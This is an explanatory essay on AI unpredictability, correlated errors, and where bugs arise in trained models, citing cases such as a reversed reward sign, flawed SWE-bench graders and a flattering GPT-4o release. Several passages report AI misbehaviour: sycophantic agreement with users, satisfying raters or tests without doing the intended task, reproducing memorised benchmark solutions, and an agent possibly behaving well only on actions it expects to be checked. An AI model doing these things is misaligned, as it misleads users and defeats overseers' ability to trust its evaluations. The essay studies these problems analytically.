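A person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, as a reader of the Arbital page objected. But Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. At one position per second, a person would need four years to reproduce one second of the search and about 700 years to reproduce a three-minute move. Vinge's principle is therefore a limit on what people can predict unaided in the time they have. A second computer could do better, though even a machine identical to Deep Blue might have chosen a different move because of timing differences.

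### Whether safety requires predicting every action

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew a stronger conclusion from the same facts. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
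2. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as it is.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict all its decisions.
4. A system is completely safe only if somebody can predict all its decisions.
5. Therefore, no superintelligence is completely safe.

Yampolskiy presents the first three steps as a proof by contradiction. He doesn't state the fourth, but his conclusion depends on it or something like it.

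The fourth step is false. People can know that an ordinary die won't land on seven without knowing which number it will land on. Similarly, a system is safe as long as its choice *y* is never in the set of dangerous actions *D*, and people may be able to establish that without knowing what *y* will be. The step also relies on equating being safe with being known to be safe. A system that nobody can predict might never hurt anyone, although people couldn't be certain of this beforehand.

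A chess program's unpredictability is harmless because none of its moves can injure anybody. A system that can write code and send messages has too many possible actions for a person to check. Yampolskiy discusses "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent can succeed through options that people did not imagine and would not understand even if they glimpsed them. He also claims that the great majority of paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe. If he is right, neither a list of forbidden actions nor knowledge of its final goal is enough to make a superintelligence safe.

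He accepts that people can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, as they can predict many physical processes without following each atom. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted at a coarser level even when predicting their details requires working through every step. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the fourth step, because safety may be one of the things people can predict at that coarser level.

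Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that the specific behaviour of a general AI may be unpredictable even if its programmers do everything right. But they think that someone who inspected its design might be able to verify that it was searching for solutions people would classify as ethical. They admit that this would be an awkward assurance to give the public, like an engineer promising that an airplane's design is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium. Such a promise is only useful if the procedure behind it would never pass an unsafe design.

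Deep Blue's programmers could make this kind of check because they had written the evaluation function themselves and checkmate has an exact definition. But "not harmful to humans" has no exact definition, and nobody writes out the aims of a trained network. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show that safe AI is impossible, but the alternative to predicting a system's decisions is to inspect its aims, which nobody can yet do reliably for the most capable systems.

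### Opponents who look for a pattern

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The first player wins a penny if the sides match, and the second wins a penny if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, the second will soon show tails every time and win every round. A more complicated pattern only delays this until the second player works it out.

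Suppose the first player shows heads with probability *p*. An opponent who always shows tails wins a penny with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, for an average gain of 2*p* − 1 per round. An opponent who always shows heads gains an average of 1 − 2*p*. If the first player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices will gain an average of 20 pennies per 100 rounds. If *p* is one half, both average gains are zero, so even an opponent who knows the player's whole method can't profit from it. However, the player can't profit from a weak opponent either.

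The 50/50 player can't predict the next round but can forecast the long run well. Over 10,000 rounds, the player can expect to break even, with about a 95% chance of finishing within 200 pennies of that. This works because the player knows the distribution the choices come from. The owner of a mechanism that nobody understands can't make such a forecast. The mechanism's choices might pass every test for randomness and still follow a pattern that an opponent finds first. If it used the digits of π instead of dice, as in Turing's example, an opponent who worked out which digits came next would win every round.

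The same reasoning supports random inspections. If customs officers open 10% of bags at random, a smuggler who sends 20 bags has a 12% chance of getting them all through (0.9<sup>20</sup> = 0.122), even if he knows the procedure. If the officers follow a fixed rule that he has learned, he can get every bag through. A company that checks a sample of an AI agent's actions should also choose the sample at random. If the agent could tell which actions the company would check, its good behaviour on those would be little evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

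Random choices can still be audited. The officers can keep their random seed secret on the day and give it afterwards to an auditor, who can confirm that they didn't single anyone out. But randomness helps only when an opponent would gain by guessing the choice and all the options are acceptable. A bank that approved mortgages by tossing a coin would be hard to manipulate, but it would make a lot of bad loans.

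### Random changes in a search

Suppose a trading program has settings numbered 1 to 7, which would earn yearly profits of $3,000, $5,000, $4,000, $2,000, $6,000, $9,000 and $7,000 respectively. The program starts at setting 1 and moves to a neighbouring setting whenever that would raise the profit. It moves to setting 2 and stops, because settings 1 and 3 are both worse. Setting 2 is a local maximum, which means it is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

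If the program also tries settings at random and keeps any improvement, each try has a three in seven chance of landing on setting 5, 6 or 7. After five tries, the program has a 94% chance of having escaped, and small steps will then lead to the best setting. With only seven settings, the program could try them all. But if it had 100 rules with seven settings each, there would be 7<sup>100</sup> combinations, far too many for any computer to try.

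Santos-Lang (2014), in *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity*, describes a trading machine that uses random changes in this way. Its "mutator" alters a set of trading rules unpredictably, while its "rule engine" uses the current rules, prices and assets to calculate deterministically how much to trade. In the background, the machine repeatedly gets an altered set of rules from the mutator, compares it with the current set in simulated trading and discards the less profitable one. Santos-Lang calls the mutator a "gadfly" machine. He notes that gadflies never converge on a known goal, so engineers usually put them inside larger systems that limit what their output can affect, as in this machine, where the mutator never makes a trade itself.

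Santos-Lang argues that each new generation of rules can earn more and never less. This is true of the simulated profits, but the real market may behave differently. A search that tries thousands of strange rules is also very good at finding mistakes in the simulator. If the programmers forget to include trading fees, the search will tend to select rules that trade constantly, and the rule engine will carry out those rules exactly. Because the rule engine makes trades repeatable but not necessarily sensible, the owner would also need something like a fixed limit on the size of any trade, a simple form of runtime assurance (a checked component that can overrule a complex one).

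A search needs variety, but that variety doesn't have to be unpredictable. A program that draws its random numbers from a fixed seed can escape local maxima just as well as one that uses truly random numbers, and its engineers can repeat the search when something goes wrong. They can also stop the search, test the surviving rules and use only those. Developers can therefore use chance to find a good design and still have a final system that behaves repeatably, unless the system keeps searching while it is in use. The trading machine does this, so tomorrow's trades will depend on rules that nobody has seen yet.

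### Diversity among decision-makers

Santos-Lang also argues more broadly that society needs machines that evaluate choices in different ways. Besides gadflies, he describes "institutional" machines that follow fixed rules, "negotiators" that adopt whatever has worked best so far, and "relational" machines that respond mostly to their closest connections. He says a society with several ways of deciding may be able to solve more kinds of problem, just as a population with several blood types can survive more kinds of plague. He therefore worries about mass-producing software modelled on a single individual, and suggests modelling it on teams capable of lasting disagreement.

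His evidence is thin. He argues that every society that survived into the modern era was diverse in this way, but without examples of uniform societies that failed, this doesn't show that diversity helped. He also relies on a self-assessment quiz that he designed himself.

Lawrence (2018), in *Decision Making and Diversity*, gives a statistical argument for a similar conclusion. He responds to the suggestion, which he attributes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that different experts' predictions should be consistent. Since all experts make some errors, he argues, "a push for consistency is a push for consistency of error". In a population with many decision-makers, he prefers varied errors to shared ones because varied errors tend to average out and don't all fall on the same people. For example, if three banks each wrongly reject 1% of good applicants, independently of each other, only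 one good applicant in a million is rejected by all three, compared with one in a hundred if the banks use the same software that always makes the same errors.

This calculation depends on the errors being independent. Butler and Finelli cited a 1986 experiment against that assumption, and the same experiment also shows how people who work separately come to make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference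 program.

Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes separately, without copying each other, since the shared failures often involved versions from both universities. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than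 others, so that different people go wrong in the same places.

They cautioned that the experiment involved one small program and showed only that using several versions may help less than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

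Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. Combining five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Using agents from different companies often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which programs from different agents both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

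Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs shared a mistake. Diversity therefore protects well against a fault that only one version has, but very little against a fault that most versions share.

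Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

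Some of this agreement may simply reflect differences in how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than the independence calculation predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither has influenced the other. The same objection applies to the 1986 experiment. It matters for explaining why the programs failed together, but not for someone who relies on them, because, as Knight and Leveson observed, joint failures matter in operation whatever their cause.

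Shared judgement is not always bad for the people affected, either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of them got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were completely random. But if every firm ranked applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. A high rate of exclusion is therefore evidence of a problem only if the firms are excluding the wrong people.

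Diversity also doesn't require unpredictability. All 27 student programs could be deterministic and readable and still differ from each other. A society can have varied decision-makers without accepting any whose behaviour nobody understands, though it will have to measure whether their errors actually differ.

### Limits on actions and on outcomes

In all these cases, people can predict what they most need to know. Sometimes the unpredictable part has only a few harmless options, as in matching pennies. Sometimes its output has to pass through something more predictable, as in the trading machine. And sometimes people can predict the outcome but not the actions, as with Deep Blue, which tended to win.

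Some real systems run two different programs for the same task and respond predictably when the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew can land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Nobody had to predict which program would fail or how, because stopping a train was safe. The method doesn't work if both programs make the same mistake, or if there is no safe state to fall back on.

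These conditions limit the premise that unpredictability weakens a forecast, but they don't refute the argument as applied to an agent that can change a live database, write its own code and contact strangers. It can take too many actions to list, and some are irreversible. Its developers would need strong evidence about the outcomes it aims for, as well as a record of successful tasks.

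## What counts as a bug in a system that learns

In ordinary software, people write every instruction, so engineers can trace a bug back to someone's mistake. With a trained network, people write the code that trains and runs it, choose an objective and collect the data, but the training procedure sets the weights that help determine how the network behaves. What it means to build AI without bugs therefore depends on which of these can contain a bug.

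An app that names a dog's breed from a photograph could go wrong in four ways:

- **Code:** a programmer swaps the red and blue values when loading each picture.
- **Objective or grader:** the program that scores the app's answers in training accepts "Labrador" for every kind of retriever.
- **Data:** somebody has labelled hundreds of beagles as basset hounds.
- **Learned behaviour:** the code, grader and labels are all correct, but when a user photographs a cat, the app names a breed of dog.

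The cat example comes from *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021), which describes how Malta regulates AI.

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) defines a fault as a defect in code or configuration, and a failure as observable wrong behaviour. The four kinds of bug above differ in where the fault lies. Someone who sees only the failure, such as a user whose beagle comes out as a basset hound, usually can't tell which kind caused it.

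### A reversed sign in the training code

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a numerical score. The score for a continuation *y* of a passage *x* was

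*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)].

Here *r* is the reward model's rating, *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, and *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gave to it. The second term penalizes drift from the original model by lowering the score of any continuation that the model in training is more likely to produce than the original was, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce incoherent text that the reward model happens to rate highly.

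While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If they had only put a minus sign in front of the whole of *R*, the score would have become −*r* + *β* log(*π*/*ρ*). Training would have favoured badly rated text and also text that the original model found improbable, and the result would have been gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and two reversals cancel. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model sought negative sentiment while the penalty still held it to natural language, which corresponds to

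*R*′(*x*, *y*) = −*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)].

A model that maximises *R* gives each continuation a probability proportional to *ρ*e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>. Under *R*′, the probability is proportional to *ρ*e<sup>−*r*/*β*</sup>. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the original model assigns equal probability to two continuations, one rated 1 and the other −1. Correct training makes the good one about 55 times as likely as the bad one, and the bug reverses that ratio. A string of gibberish that the original model gave a billionth of the probability of either would stay extremely rare under *R*′, even with a rating of −3. The text remained fluent because *ρ* is a factor in both formulas.

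The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that lets Toyota's workers stop a production line.

This was a bug by any definition, because the formula was an exact specification and the code did not match it. A single reversed sign would have done less damage, because the model would have produced gibberish and nobody would have thought it was working.

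### Three faults in the code that runs a model

A well-trained model can also give bad answers because of the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Cause | Versions of Claude | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, from 5 August | The routing software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour |
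| Stray characters, from 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes made unsuitable tokens highly probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure published |
| Missing tokens, from late August | New code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure published |

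The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across the servers. It also affected some people far more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The stray characters were easier to recognise. For example, a few people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

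The compiler fault went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software on the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround and later found that two parts of the calculation used different precision, 16 bits and 32 bits, and so could identify different tokens as the most probable. The compiler's default settings allowed this mismatch, so the fault lay in Anthropic's own code, which relied on both parts giving the same result even though the compiler had never guaranteed it.

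In August 2025, the engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. This time the compiler was at fault, because the results fell outside even the approximation's loose limits. The two failures looked alike to users, and engineers could tell which component was at fault only from the components' specifications.

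Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until the end of the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations in question. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

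### Graders that reward the wrong thing

Developers can correctly code an objective that doesn't express what they wanted. In the 2019 project with the reversed sign, researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and online posts. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for posts and 98% for news. Yet raters preferred one model's summaries of the posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

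None of this code was wrong. If the specification was "produce summaries that raters prefer", the model met it very well. If it was "write a good summary", the model arguably didn't, but that specification is too vague to check.

Graders that are programs can be wrong in more definite ways. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and hidden tests grade the change as correct or incorrect. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

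OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
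- In 18.8%, they checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the project had repaired at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The auditors chose problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed, plus any among the 362 that nobody audited.

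OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers found some tests that were too strict and many that were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

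The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from lax tests and others from guessing or remembering what a strict test required.

The grader's specification is the task description, so a test that rejects a correct solution is a bug in the grader. Such a bug does more than produce a misleading score, because OpenAI uses these results in decisions about safety and whether to release a model. If a developer used the same tests as rewards in training, the model would also learn to satisfy their faulty requirements.

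### Faults in the data

The SWE-bench Verified audit also found evidence that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The problems and solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added a parameter of that name in a later version.

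Training code can work perfectly even when benchmark problems end up in the training data. Whether this counts as a bug depends on whether the developer had a rule exact enough to check, such as "no benchmark problem may appear in the training data". Mislabelled photographs of beagles violate an equally clear rule, that labels must be correct. But an app that identifies dog breeds may also fail on a rare breed because its training set has only a dozen photographs of that breed. Unless somebody has specified how many are enough, the data doesn't violate any rule.

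Faulty code can also feed a model the wrong data. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Colossal-AI, a program for training large models, that loaded the same prompts over and over instead of moving on to new ones. The stored data were fine, so an engineer who checked only the data files would have missed the bug.

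### Unwanted behaviour from correct code

Ellul and colleagues explain that AI software without bugs will learn from its training data as intended and act accordingly. But it may still behave in ways people didn't expect if the training was insufficient, the data were unbalanced or the model was too simple for the task, and checking the code can't rule this out.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything its users said, and withdrew it three days later. When one user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models that the training run had looked healthy on the company's measurements. Excessive agreement is plainly a defect in an adviser, but it's hard to say exactly how much is too much.

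A more trivial case is harder to classify. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they were nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The habit then spread to other personalities during training. The reward was a fault in the grader, but no grader had rewarded goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI contrasts the case with "model bugs" that engineers can trace to a specific change.

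One answer is that unwanted behaviour of this kind isn't a bug. A bug is something engineers can find and correct, and here there may be no wrong line of code, score or label for them to find. If every false conclusion of the kind Turing expected counts as a bug, "free of bugs" means "perfect", and nobody can check that a system is perfect.

The opposite answer is that the behavior is a bug because people caused it. They chose the training method and the data, and they decided that the model was ready. The only thing missing is a specification, which they were also responsible for writing. If a bug had to violate a specification, a company could make its product free of bugs by never writing one. Correct code also doesn't help someone who follows the model's bad advice.

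The two sides can agree on more cases once developers write partial specifications. If the makers of the dog app adopt the rule "never name a breed when there is no dog in the picture", naming a breed for the cat becomes a bug, even though the software hasn't changed. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave, and the exact rules in them can serve the same purpose, but requests for honesty or good judgement can't, at least until somebody finds a way to check them.

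The narrower definition is more useful to engineers because with it they know what to look for and when they have finished. It also makes "free of bugs" a much weaker promise than it sounds. A company could truthfully make that promise about a model as agreeable as GPT-4o was in April 2025, as long as the model's specification didn't mention flattery.

### How common silent bugs are

A silent bug gives a wrong result without an error message, so it is harder to notice than a bug that crashes the program. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no single check can reliably catch all silent bugs, because they take too many forms.

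In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, and found 90 silent errors. They analysed the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked normal but contained more mistakes.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a standard test. Asked for the total of a food order, it priced the three items correctly but then added the wrong numbers and answered $100 instead of $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a mistake in how vLLM, the software running the model, limited how much earlier text the model could use.

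About 19% of the errors involved no mistake in the program's logic, only rounding errors that had built up. Whether those are bugs depends on how much inaccuracy the specification allows. Gu and colleagues built a tool that separates the two by comparing a suspect program with a trusted one:

error ratio = (suspect program's distance from the precise result) / (trusted program's distance from the precise result).

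The precise result comes from running the trusted program at full precision. The distances are measured with both programs running at the lower precision people normally use. A ratio near 1 suggests ordinary rounding. If the ratio rises at one component and stays high, the bug is probably there. The tool named the right component on its first attempt 80% of the time and cost about $30 per case. It needs a trusted program to compare with, which in effect serves as the specification. Learned behaviour has no equivalent, because nobody has a reference model known to behave as it should.

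Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied the compiler that makes models run faster in PyTorch, one of the main software packages for building neural networks. Of the 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, 138 concerned the compiler, and 57 of those (41%) involved silently wrong results. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from training properly. The researchers tried five existing testing tools on a set of silent bugs, and together the tools detected only about a third of them.

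The 41% comes from reports that developers considered urgent, so it may overstate the share of all compiler bugs that give wrong results. In an earlier study of 575 bugs in other deep-learning compilers, 26% gave wrong results.

Yu and colleagues examined 308 resolved bugs in three programs for training and running large models. Wrong output was among the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and failed installations. Developers fixed 48% of the bugs by changing ten lines of code or fewer. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on checking the software that trains language models, reports that in the largest sample, from 2023, 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks gave wrong results without a crash.

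These studies suggest that roughly a quarter of known bugs in such software are silent, with a larger share in some compilers. The true share is probably higher, because researchers can only count bugs that somebody has noticed. People notice a crash at once but may never notice a slightly worse model.

### Bugs that come and go

A program can seem random when a bug's effects depend on something nobody records. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation of the accidents.

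At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed an X for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to an E for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software missed any correction finished within that time. The machine then delivered a far stronger beam than the treatment required. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first because they entered the data too slowly. After a second accident, the operator and the hospital's physicist repeated the entries until they realised that typing speed mattered.

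The Therac-25's software was just as faulty on the days when the machine worked. In the formula *y* = *f*(*u*, *r*, *h*), typing speed belonged to *h*, the circumstances that affect a computation but aren't part of the request. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault in its software, but separate safety circuits stopped it from overdosing anyone. The manufacturer reused some of the old code in the Therac-25 and left those circuits out.

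The compiler bug at Anthropic was similarly intermittent. It depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Yu and colleagues also describe a bug in Microsoft's DeepSpeed software that gave different results for identical inputs, even with a fixed random seed.

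Unpredictability from other causes makes bugs harder to find. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80% of test tasks, and a new fault ruins 0.8% of its answers at random, lowering its success rate to 79.4%. Engineers would need about 62,000 tasks for each version of the software to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with a standard statistical test. If the fault ruined 16% of answers, they would need about 180 per version.

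If the model gave repeatable answers, engineers could send the same requests to the old and new software and look for any difference. By the 3/*n* rule, 375 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the smaller fault ruins. But the comparison only works if the two versions otherwise give identical answers, and many harmless software changes alter the rounding, which can change the answers.

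## The argument for building AI free of bugs

Most companies release software with bugs and fix them when users complain, which works well enough for a dating site or a photo app. Some researchers argue that this won't work for advanced AI, for four reasons. A system that searches for the best option tends to find whatever option a bug has made look best. A capable system can find flaws in the software around it. A bug in the AI core can disable the means of correcting it. And some failures are so bad that there would be no chance to fix the bug afterward.

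### How the demand developed

The argument developed in work on hypothetical machines more intelligent than people. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) divided failures to build a beneficial AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work as its programmers think it does, because they have misunderstood their own code. In a philosophical failure, the programmers have tried to build the wrong thing, so even if they succeeded, it would help nobody.

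An AI system can fail technically even when every line of its code is correct. In a story that AI researchers often tell, which may be apocryphal, the US Army had a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted a fresh set of the researchers' photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers' photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used this story as an example of technical failure, along with a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to value human happiness. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, saying that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network.

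Yudkowsky took chip design as his model for avoiding technical failure. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the intermediate steps of the proof, a program fills in the details, and a simple checker confirms every step. Yudkowsky argued that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten, and that an AI might use a similar method when it rewrites its own code. Such an AI would need to be very reliable, because a small risk of corrupting its goals at each rewrite adds up over many rewrites.

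In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned these concerns into a research agenda for MIRI. They argued that when mistakes could be catastrophic, extensive testing and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough. Designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why they should expect it to succeed. For example, it would have been hard to justify trusting a chess program's shortcuts before 1950, when Claude Shannon described the ideal solution as a search through a tree of moves. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" and left it off the agenda mainly because many others were already studying it. But they called mistakes in early AI systems "inevitable" and made tolerance of errors one of the agenda's main goals.

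Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave bugs a similarly limited place. Their priorities, first published in 2015, were the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They divided research on robust AI into four areas:

- **Verification:** proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system with those properties doesn't still behave badly.
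- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mentions "freedom from bugs" under security, because attackers often get in through bugs. It sums up control with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", which assumes that some errors will get through.

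Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made the most demanding version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). They wrote that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to ensure that no attack gets past the safety mechanisms, because a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. They conceded that nobody can achieve this, since every security system eventually fails.

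### Searches that select for bugs

Suppose a program scores a million possible actions from 0 to 100, and a bug gives one harmful action a score of 1,000. A program that chose at random would take the harmful action once in a million times, while one that always chose the highest score would take it every time. If the second program had time to score only a thousand actions, picked at random, it would have a 0.1% chance of taking the harmful one. If it could score 100,000, the chance would be 10%. A faster computer therefore makes the same bug more dangerous.

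The serious bugs are the ones that make a bad option look extremely good. If a bug gave one action too low a score, the program would lose almost nothing, because that action is very unlikely to have been the best of the million. Small errors also do limited damage, even if every score contains one. If all the actions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of a million actions will look about 4.9 points better than it is, compared with 3.2 points for the highest-scoring of a thousand.

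Such a bug can also be easy to find. Testers who tried actions at random would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of hitting the harmful one, but a single run of the full search would reveal it, provided the harmful action is available during the test. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It couldn't have found that solution in a simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant. No component was faulty, so fixing bugs would not have prevented this.

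One objection is that few modern systems work like the program with a million actions. A language model normally produces one token after another without scoring a million complete plans. Designers who use a search can also weaken it, for example by having the program choose at random among the 10,000 highest-scoring actions. It would then take the harmful one only about once in 10,000 choices, though it would usually miss the best action too.

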